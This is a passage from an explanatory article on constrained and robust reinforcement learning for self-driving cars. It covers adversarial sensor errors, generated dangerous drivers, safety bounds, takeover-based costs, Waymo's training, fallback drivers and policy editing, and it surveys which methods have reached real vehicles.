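On the drone task, adversarial training was worse than no defence. The errors in these tests were two to four times as large as those in the original training, which probably explains much of the disagreement. A policy trained to handle errors of one size may not respond sensibly to larger ones. The output penalty roughly halved the drone's reward when its readings were accurate.

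A safety margin also helped. Some policies for the corridor car, trained with the constrained method FOCOPS, drove more slowly and had no violations until the errors became very large, but they earned 7% to 15% less reward.

Fan, Jiang and colleagues also tested a policy on one MetaDrive map, where only exceeding 10 kilometres an hour counted as unsafe. The attack raised the number of speeding steps from 0.01 to about 12 per episode and reduced reward by only 4%. A small physical robot driving around an indoor track left the track on 17 of 19 runs under attack, but never with accurate readings or random errors of the same size. The attack did not need access to the policy's internals, so keeping them secret isn't enough protection.

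### False readings during a left turn

Two studies by many of the same researchers tested constrained driving policies in the SUMO traffic simulator. The policy controlled only the car's acceleration as it turned left across oncoming traffic, and it observed the car's own motion and the six nearest vehicles. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) allowed errors at every step, while *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) allowed them on at most five steps per episode, in episodes of up to 30 steps.

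The table gives each study's collision rates for SAC-Lagrangian, an ordinary constrained method, and for its own defended policy. The size is the largest change allowed to any number the policy receives.

| Size of error | Every step: SAC-Lagrangian | Every step: defended | Five steps: SAC-Lagrangian | Five steps: defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 4% | – | – |
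| 0.03 | 83% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| 0.05 | 92% | 13% | 51% | 4% |
| 0.07 | – | – | 61% | 39% |

SAC-Lagrangian was almost perfectly safe with accurate sensor readings, but five false readings, a type of error its constraint had never covered, made it crash in about a third of episodes.

Both defended policies combine adversarial training with a limit on how much the policy's output may change when its readings are false. A Lagrange multiplier enforces this limit, as it would a cost limit. The 2025 method adds a second constraint that keeps the car cautious when its readings are accurate. The 2026 method draws half of each training batch from steps with false readings, because these steps would otherwise be too rare to learn from.

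With accurate readings, the 2026 policy drove about 13% more slowly than SAC-Lagrangian, so some of its safety may come from lower speed. It collided in 39% of episodes once errors in the readings reached 0.07. This kind of training can also be unreliable. DARRL, an older defence, collided in 1.5% of episodes in the first study and 18% in the second, both with accurate readings.

The 2025 policy's collision rate was lower with errors of up to 0.05 than with errors of up to 0.03. The larger limit allows every error the smaller one does, so the same policy's worst-case collision rate can't be lower at 0.05. Either the policies differed, or the attack at 0.05 missed errors that would have caused more crashes. A test like this can prove a policy is vulnerable, but a low collision rate may only mean the attack was weak.

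Fan, Wei and colleagues also changed the amount of traffic. Every method adapted well when errors were at most 0.01, but with larger errors, several did much worse in the denser traffic. A policy that handles each change separately may therefore still fail when both happen together.

### Training against dangerous drivers

The readings can also be accurate while another driver does something the car has never encountered. Real recordings contain few such moments, so researchers generate them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, started with 500 nine-second Waymo scenarios. Their method keeps the first second of each one and changes what a single nearby vehicle does next:

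1. A network trained to predict traffic proposes 32 paths for that vehicle and estimates how likely a real driver would be to take each one.
2. The program compares these paths with the learning car's last five drives through the same scenario.
3. It multiplies each path's likelihood by its chance of causing a collision, and chooses the path with the highest result.

Suppose a real driver would take path A 30% of the time and path B 10% of the time. Path A collides with one of the car's five recent drives, and path B collides with four. If the five drives count equally, A scores $0.3\times0.2=0.06$ and B scores $0.1\times0.8=0.08$, so the program chooses B. A wild swerve that hits the car every time but has a likelihood of 0.1% scores only 0.001. Once the car has learned to avoid B, the program will choose a different path.

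The policy trained on 400 scenarios and took its test on the other 100, both as recorded and with a dangerous driver added:

| Training | Crashes, ordinary traffic | Route completed, ordinary traffic | Crashes, dangerous traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 19.9% | 73% | 43.3% |
| Hand-written dangerous drivers | 15.6% | 62% | 30.3% |
| Dangerous drivers generated once, in advance | 17.2% | 69% | 37.0% |
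| CAT, updated as the car learns | 13.4% | 72% | 28.2% |

CAT also cut crashes by about a third in ordinary traffic, without reducing how much of its route the car completed. This is better evidence than the result in dangerous traffic, because CAT generated the dangerous drivers used in that test. Training against hand-written attacks reduced crashes too, but partly by making the car overcautious. Each scenario had only one hostile vehicle, and none had a dangerous pedestrian or cyclist.

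*From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a generator that looks for collisions may produce some the car can't avoid, such as being hit from behind by a vehicle in its blind spot. The car gets the same penalty whatever it does, so it learns nothing useful and may become too timid to drive normally. Their method trains the generator to prefer dangerous situations that a rule-based expert driver can survive. A second network predicts which of these the car's current policy is likely to fail, and training concentrates on those.

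Mei and colleagues report that this lowered the collision rate and raised route completion in both ordinary and dangerous traffic, with up to 40.6% fewer training steps than the methods they compared it with. On ordinary Waymo traffic, *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) reported collision rates of 16% for its own method and 18% for CAT, a difference within the margin of error. Its method completed more of the route, 77% compared with 67%.

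Recent results are similar for planners that drive from camera images and do not use constrained reinforcement learning. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that training on generated dangerous scenes cut one planner's collision rate from 28.0% to 12.2% and another's from 37.5% to 19.2%, with little effect on normal driving. These tests were *closed-loop*, meaning that the planner's actions affected what happened next. Tests that only compared planned routes with recorded traffic did not reliably predict the closed-loop results.

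In *RiskStage* (2026), three planners drove best in closed-loop tests when dangerous scenes made up 25% or 50% of the training data. Training only on dangerous scenes led to the fewest collisions on recorded dangerous scenarios, but worse closed-loop driving.

### What a robust constraint can certify

Adversarial training guarantees nothing about errors that the attack didn't find. A *robust* version of the CMDP covers them by applying the cost limit to the worst possible errors of a given size:

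$$\max_{\pi}\;J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{\nu\in B_\epsilon}J_c(\pi\circ\nu)\le d$$

Here $\nu$ is any way of altering the readings that keeps them within $\epsilon$ of their true values at every step, and $\pi\circ\nu$ is the policy acting on the altered readings. If a policy meets this constraint, its expected cost stays within $d$ for every error up to that size, whether from an attacker or a faulty sensor. The limit applies to the average cost, so it still allows some violations. The worst case is difficult to calculate.

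Liu and colleagues proved a bound that avoids this calculation. It applies to any policy that meets the limit with accurate readings:

$$J_c(\pi\circ\nu)\;\le\;d+2CHL\epsilon\,\big(1+4\gamma HL\epsilon\big)\big(p+\gamma H\big),\qquad H=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

$H$ is roughly the number of steps over which costs count, $C$ is the largest cost of a single step, and $p$ is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state in one step. $L$ measures how sharply the policy reacts to a change in its readings. With $L=1$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, false readings can change the probability of any action by at most 5 percentage points.

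The bound is far too loose even for such a steady policy. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $C=p=1$, it allows the discounted cost to exceed the limit by about 20,800, although a policy that is unsafe at every step has a discounted cost of only 100. The bound keeps the excess to about 1 only if false readings change the probability of an action by no more than 0.005 percentage points.

*TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) estimates the worst case more directly. It trains a critic with a recursion like the one for ordinary safety cost, but at each future step the recursion uses the action with the highest expected cost that any false reading within $\epsilon$ could make the policy take. Suppose the policy would brake if it had the true distance to a lorry, with an expected cost of 0.02, but would accelerate if the reading were half a metre too long, with an expected cost of 0.30. The critic uses 0.30,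 and the policy has to keep this worst-case estimate within the limit.

Xu and colleagues proved that the exact recursion converges to the highest cost that errors within $\epsilon$ can cause. In practice, a neural network learns the estimate from samples, so it can be too low, as with any other critic. Their method greatly reduced violations in four simulated tasks where the errors grew over time. They argue that defences against single-step errors fail in this case. The theorem does not cover errors that grow beyond $\epsilon$.

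Even an exact certificate would cover only small errors. If lidar distances of 0 to 50 metres are scaled to between 0 and 1, an $\epsilon$ of 0.05 allows each distance to be wrong by up to 2.5 metres. If the lidar misses a lorry 10 metres ahead and reports open road, the reading is 1 instead of 0.2, an error sixteen times the size the certificate allows.

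## Has any of this been used to train real cars?

Reinforcement learning has helped train real cars, including Waymo's driverless taxis. But published work doesn't show that any car on public roads learned under a formal safety constraint or with safe sets like SAVED's. Constrained policies have driven small robots and model cars. Waymo says it trains with rewards and penalties in a simulator and separately checks every path its cars plan.

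Developers train real cars in three ways, each with a different safety requirement. A car can learn on the road while a person sits ready to take over. It must be safe while it learns, because every mistake happens to a real vehicle. A car can also learn in a simulator and then drive with a fixed policy. The finished policy must be safe and stay safe outside the simulator. Developers can also adjust a policy using recordings from cars already in service. Each new version must be safe on the road, including in situations the old version already handled well.

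### Fifteen minutes on a private road

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) taught a two-seat electric Renault to follow a lane along 250 metres of private road. They described this as the first use of deep reinforcement learning on a full-sized autonomous vehicle. An earlier team had taught a car to follow a GPS route where there were no obstacles.

The car observed the road through a single camera and chose its steering angle and target speed. Its reward was its forward speed. When the car left the lane and could not recover, the safety driver took control, which ended the episode and stopped the reward. The only way to increase the total reward was therefore to drive further without a takeover. An episode also ended if the car exceeded 10 kilometres an hour. After each episode, the driver returned the car to the centre of the lane while the onboard computer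 spent about 25 seconds updating the networks.

In the best run, the car learned from a compressed version of the camera image. After 11 training episodes, which covered 195.5 metres and took 15 minutes, it drove the whole road without the safety driver intervening. Learning from raw pixels took 35 episodes, 298.8 metres and 37 minutes, and the safety driver had to intervene once in the test. A car that drove straight at a constant speed needed 11 interventions.

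The car learned quickly, but an episode ended about every 18 metres in the best run and every 9 metres in the other. The algorithm had no safety constraint, so safety depended on the driver and the low speed. If the car veered 5 degrees off course and the driver took one second to respond, it would move 24 centimetres sideways at 10 kilometres an hour, but 2.4 metres at 100 kilometres an hour, which would put it in the next lane.

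Kendall and colleagues also had to limit the car's exploration. The algorithm explored by adding random noise to the car's actions, and more noise would have covered more possibilities but made the car harder for the safety driver to anticipate. They also noted that the safety driver takes over less often as the car improves, so each kilometre provides less information.

A policy can also keep learning while it drives. *Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving via Real-Time Recurrent RL* (2026) describes policies that update after every step, in a racing simulator and on a real line-tracking task. The simulated drivers improved over ten laps. However, the method was sensitive to its settings, and finding good ones took several rounds of trials. On a road, those trials would mean extra work for a safety driver.

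### Turning a takeover into a safety cost

A takeover can also count as a safety cost. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, developed a method called EGPO, in which an expert watches the learner and replaces any action that the expert would be very unlikely to choose. If $\mathcal{E}(a\mid s)$ is the expert's probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, then

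$$(\text{action taken},\ \text{cost})=\begin{cases}(a,\ 0) & \text{if } \mathcal{E}(a\mid s)\ge\eta\\ (\text{the expert's action},\ 1) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the learner proposes accelerating into a junction where the expert would almost certainly brake, the expert brakes and the learner incurs a cost of 1. The designer sets a limit on the expected total cost, and a PID-controlled Lagrange multiplier enforces it.

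Without the limit, the learner can earn a high reward by driving so badly that the expert does all the driving. When Peng and colleagues removed the limit, the learner drove straight toward the edge of the road. It completed none of its test trips because the expert was not there to take over.

They also proved a bound on the expected discounted number of unsafe steps during training:

$$\hat V\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\Big(1+\frac{1}{\eta}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}K_\eta\Big)$$

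Here $\epsilon$ is the highest probability that the expert's own action leads to an unsafe state, and $K_\eta$ measures how wide a range of actions the expert accepts. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\eta=0.05$ and $K_\eta=1$, the bound is $12{,}000\,\epsilon$. If the expert errs once in 1,000 steps, the bound is 12 unsafe steps. To lower it to one, the expert could err only once in 12,000 steps.

In practice, EGPO had almost no collisions during training. Each of the five training runs in the MetaDrive simulator lasted about 200,000 steps, or 11 hours of driving. The learners then drove without the expert on 50 new scenes:

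| Method | Reached the destination | Collision cost per trip |
|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 85% | 0.56 |
| The expert itself | 86% | 1.26 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 65% | 2.21 |
| CPO | 21% | 1.71 |
| Copying the expert's recorded driving | 57% | 0.13 |

EGPO's learner collided less than the expert that taught it, but it still averaged more than one collision every two trips. It was safe in training mainly because the expert was there. The policy that copied the expert's recordings had the fewest collisions, partly because it drove at about 15 kilometres an hour, compared with 28 for EGPO.

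EGPO's collision total also leaves out the collisions its expert had while learning. The expert was a policy trained for a long time in the simulator with PPO-Lagrangian. A human expert would avoid this problem, and Peng and colleagues ran a small trial in which a person with a steering wheel and pedals supervised a learner on a single simulated map. After 15,000 steps, or roughly 50 minutes, the learner succeeded on 90% of its trips. SAC-Lagrangian needed 185,000 steps for a similar result. Peng and colleagues left tests on a physical robot to future work.

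*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022) describes a related method, HACO, which learns from human takeovers and uses a constraint to stop the learner from relying on the human too much. HACO was safer during training than the reinforcement learning and imitation methods in the comparison, but the resulting policy drove slowly and gave way too often at intersections, because people usually intervene by slowing the car down. Some later methods that learn from human guidance have been tested in real traffic.

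EGPO limits how often the supervisor takes over, so its constraint can miss crashes. If another car runs a red light and the supervisor doesn't notice in time, no takeover happens, and the crash adds nothing to EGPO's safety cost. The constraint therefore depends on the supervisor's attention, which tends to fade when the car rarely needs help.

### A cost limit on a very small vehicle

In *CRLLK* (2025), Gao, Singh and colleagues, mostly from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, transferred a constrained policy from simulation to a physical Duckiebot, a small robot that steers by camera. The policy was rewarded for the distance it travelled. One constraint limited its average distance from the centre of the lane and another limited collisions, each with its own Lagrange multiplier.

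They first tested the policies in simulation, over 100 episodes with two training runs for each method. One version chose from a short list of actions, and the other could set its controls to any value in a range.

| Policy | Average distance from lane centre (limit 5 cm) | Collision cost per episode (limit 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained, short list of actions | 6.6 cm | 0.17 |
| Fixed reward, short list of actions | 9.9 cm | 0.38 |
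| Constrained, range of actions | 3.1 cm | 0.05 |
| Fixed reward, range of actions | 10.4 cm | 0.34 |

The constrained policies kept to the lane better, collided less and travelled further on average than those with a fixed reward. But both exceeded the collision limit, one more than eightfold and the other by two and a half times.

The physical Duckiebot then drove a small loop, a zig-zag course and a loop with obstacles. Gao, Singh and colleagues published a video and reported that the robot adapted to real lighting and drove smoothly. They gave no collision figures for these runs, so the demonstration shows that a constrained policy can drive a physical robot, but not that it still meets its limits outside the simulator.

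### Waymo's penalties for getting too close

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in the United States, has published more about its training than most developers. Its researchers and colleagues at Google combined imitation of human drivers with reinforcement learning, as Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, describe. Imitation taught the policy to drive naturally, and two penalties discouraged dangerous driving:

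$$R=\min(d_{\text{car}}-1,\;0)\;+\;\text{clip}(-1-d_{\text{edge}},\;-2,\;0)$$

Here $d_{\text{car}}$ is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, and $d_{\text{edge}}$ is the distance to the edge of the road, which is negative while the car is on it. Clipping keeps the second penalty between −2 and 0. A car 0.4 metres from another vehicle and well inside its lane gets a penalty of −0.6. These are fixed penalties rather than a constraint. The designers also set the weight on imitation by hand.

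The data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, split into ten-second segments. A separate network identified the segments most likely to lead to a collision or near miss. This table shows results for policies trained on the hardest 10% of segments. A failure is a collision or leaving the road.

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, compared with the human |
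|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (behavior cloning) | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation in a simulator (MGAIL) | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Both combined | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

The combined method cut failures in the hardest segments by 38% compared with the better imitation method. Across all segments, however, that imitation method failed slightly less often and covered more distance. Reinforcement learning therefore helped most in rare, dangerous situations, where there were few human examples to copy.

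A failure rate of 2.8% per ten-second segment is about one failure every six minutes, which would be intolerable on a road. But the simulator caused some of these failures. The other vehicles replayed recorded movements and could not react, so a car that drove more slowly than the original driver might be hit from behind. Lu and colleagues examined 40 of the combined policy's failures and attributed 15 to this cause. They suggested adding an explicit safety constraint in future work.

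By late 2025, Waymo was using reinforcement learning as part of training the software that drives its taxis. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an "inner" loop in which the software drives in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties for its actions. In an "outer" loop, a program called the Critic searches the fleet's recordings for poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives, trains the software on them, tests it in simulation and releases it after a safety review.

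Waymo's cars also have a separate onboard system that checks every proposed path. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls it a "hard backstop" against paths that risk a collision or break physical limits or traffic laws. It serves the same purpose as an action filter. But it uses AI itself, and Waymo's posts don't prove that it always leaves the car a safe action or report how often it intervenes.

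Waymo reports a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. This is strong evidence that the system as a whole is safe, though 200 million miles is too few to show that its fatality rate is as low as that of human drivers. We can't tell from the reduction how much of it came from reinforcement learning rather than better sensors, maps or the onboard check.

### When the simulator is wrong

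A policy that learns in a simulator may rely on details that differ on the road. For example, if it learns to brake as late as the simulated brakes allow, it will cause a crash if the real brakes are weaker.

Many developers now train in *world models*, neural networks that predict what the car's sensors will observe after each action. Unlike a recording, a world model lets the scene respond to the car, but the learner can exploit the model's mistakes. For example, if a pedestrian sometimes vanishes from the predicted images, the learner may receive no penalty for driving towards the pedestrian.

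Most results reported for large driving models in the second half of 2026 come from simulation. In *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), reinforcement learning cut the rate of leaving the road from 24% to 12%, but progress fell from 54% to 48% and close encounters with other road users rose slightly. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports fewer collisions and more completed scenarios across 1,000 simulated test scenes after training in a world model.

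There is less public evidence from the road. Engineers have deployed and tested a large driving model on a vehicle, according to the acknowledgements in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). *X-World 1.6* (2026) reports that its reinforcement learning system has run from end to end and that road testers noticed better driving. It omits the quantitative road results and the training details, and refers instead to a public method, RoXDrive, whose reward accounts for safety, progress, comfort and keeping to the centre of the lane. Readers can't tell whether the private version adds a constraint.

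### Falling back on a driver that already works

A new policy is less risky if an older one can take over. *SafetyNet* (2021) describes a learned planner with a rule-based fallback, which its developers tested on a real car in downtown San Francisco. The fallback was a separate safety check, but the planner learned by imitating 300 hours of human driving, without reinforcement learning.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to reinforcement learning in *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars*. A rule-based driver normally controls the car. The learned policy takes over only if the rule-based driver seems to be performing poorly and confidence in the learned policy is high. They tested this in a simulated two-lane roundabout.

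*Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) extended it to a policy that keeps improving with data from its own driving. The method aims to ensure that more training never makes the car drive worse and that the car always performs at least as well as its default driver. The researchers tested it in simulation and on an experimental vehicle, which they also demonstrated at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics.

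Suppose a car uses a learned policy only when the worst-case estimate of the policy's score is higher than the default driver's score. In some situation, the default driver scores 0.80 and the learned policy's estimated score is 0.90, but with so little data that its true score could be as low as 0.75. The car keeps the default driver. If more data raises the worst-case estimate to 0.85, the car switches to the learned policy.

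This kind of guarantee is relative to the default driver. If the default driver crashes on 1% of difficult left turns, a learned policy that crashes just as often satisfies it. A policy that crashes slightly more often could also satisfy it if driving faster raised its score enough. A cost limit set at the default driver's crash rate would rule out the extra crashes.

### Correcting a policy without spoiling it

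A policy adjusted after deployment might forget some of what it learned earlier, so several recent methods leave the original network unchanged and train a small addition to it. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a policy that learns corrections to the path and speed planned by a large driving model. *AXE* (2026) freezes a planner with 48.3 million parameters and trains about half a million new parameters, with a penalty for moving too far from the original policy.

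That penalty discourages change rather than danger. AXE also has a filter that removes unsafe candidate paths, but the filter relies on what the planner detects on the road ahead. It will miss any cyclist the planner misses, and it can also miss vehicles behind the car.

*DriveFoundry* (2026) uses the car's failures to choose new training cases and mixes in older data to preserve existing skills. Its problem formulation includes hard constraints on which actions the policy may take, which is closer to action masking than to a limit on average cost. Including these constraints in the formulation is not evidence that a car on the road satisfies them.

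*Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, November 2026) proposed changing a policy only where it is going wrong. The paper divides the states that matter into two groups. The *feasible set* $\mathcal{F}$ contains states from which the original policy will stay safe forever. The *recoverable set* contains states from which the original policy would eventually crash or leave the road, but other actions could bring the car safely back to $\mathcal{F}$.

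The edited policy is

$$\pi_r(s)=\pi(s)+g(s)\,\delta(s)$$

where $\pi$ is the original policy, $\delta$ is a learned correction and $g$ is a gate. The gate is 0 in the feasible set, so the car drives exactly as before. It is 1 in the recoverable set, where the correction steers the car back. To find the recoverable set, Guan and Li calculate a score:

$$G(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s\in\mathcal{F}\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is unsafe}\\ \beta\,\max_a G(s') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

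Here $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$, and $\beta$ is a discount factor below 1. With $\beta=0.9$, a state three steps from the feasible set scores $0.9^3\approx0.73$, and a state from which the car can't return to that set scores 0.

Guan and Li proved that the car stays safe as long as every disturbance leaves it in one of the two sets. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics and exact knowledge of both sets, but in practice neural networks estimate the sets. The gate opens when the estimated feasibility falls below 0.3 and the recovery score is at least 0.1, and it closes when feasibility rises above 0.9.

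Like SAVED's safe set, the estimated feasible set can include states where the car stayed safe only by luck. The network learns the set from simulated drives of limited length, and every state along a drive counts as feasible if the drive ends without the car crashing or leaving the road.

Guan and Li tested the method on 1,708 simulated scenarios from nuPlan. The original policy had crashed or left the road in 244 of them. For comparison, they retrained the whole policy with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same unsafe scenarios.

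| Policy | Unsafe scenarios repaired (of 244) | Safe scenarios kept safe (of 1,464) | Unsafe scenarios in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 244 (14%) |
| Edited | 117 (48.0%) | 1,451 (99.1%) | 140 (8%) |
| Retrained | 111 (45.5%) | 871 (59.5%) | 726 (43%) |

Retraining repaired almost as many failures but caused 593 new ones, so the car became about three times as likely to fail. Editing caused 13 new failures, so its net reduction in unsafe scenarios was 43%. It also left 127 of the original failures, some of which may have been impossible to repair.

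In one scenario, a vehicle pulled out from the side as the car approached a red light. The original policy braked and collided. The edited policy made three brief corrections, which raised the car's speed from 7.3 to 8.2 metres per second, and the car passed with about half a metre to spare. But the other vehicle was following a recording and could not react, while a real driver might also have sped up, or stopped. Speeding up near a red light is also a risky habit to learn. Guan and Li did not test the method on a real car.

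### What is known about cars on public roads

The clearest examples differ both in how they handle danger and in how far they got from the simulator:

| Work | How it handles danger | Where the vehicle drove |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall and colleagues, 2018 | Takeover by a safety driver | Private road |
| Peng and colleagues, 2021 | Formal limit on takeovers | Simulator |
| Gao, Singh and colleagues, 2025 | Formal limits on collisions and lane position | Simulator, then a small robot |
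| Lu and colleagues, 2022 | Fixed penalties | Simulated replays of real traffic |
| Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023 | Fallback to a default driver | Experimental vehicle |
| Guan and Li, 2026 | Learned gate and correction | Simulator |
| *X-World 1.6*, 2026 | Not disclosed | Road tests |
| Waymo, 2026 | Penalties in training and a separate onboard check | Public roads, without a human driver |

None of this work shows a full-sized car driving in public traffic with a policy trained under a cost limit. The constrained policies tested on physical vehicles drove the Duckiebot and the one-tenth-scale race car described earlier. LMPC, which uses safe sets, has controlled a full-scale race car on a closed course.

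Waymo learns from its fleet's past driving by using the recordings to find mistakes and create better examples. It does not describe a rule like SAVED's that a plan must end near an earlier success.

Waymo has not disclosed whether its simulator training also includes a cost limit, and the developers of X-World 1.6 have withheld all their training details. Either company could be using a Lagrange multiplier without outsiders knowing, because a policy trained with one looks the same on the road as a policy trained with a well-chosen penalty.
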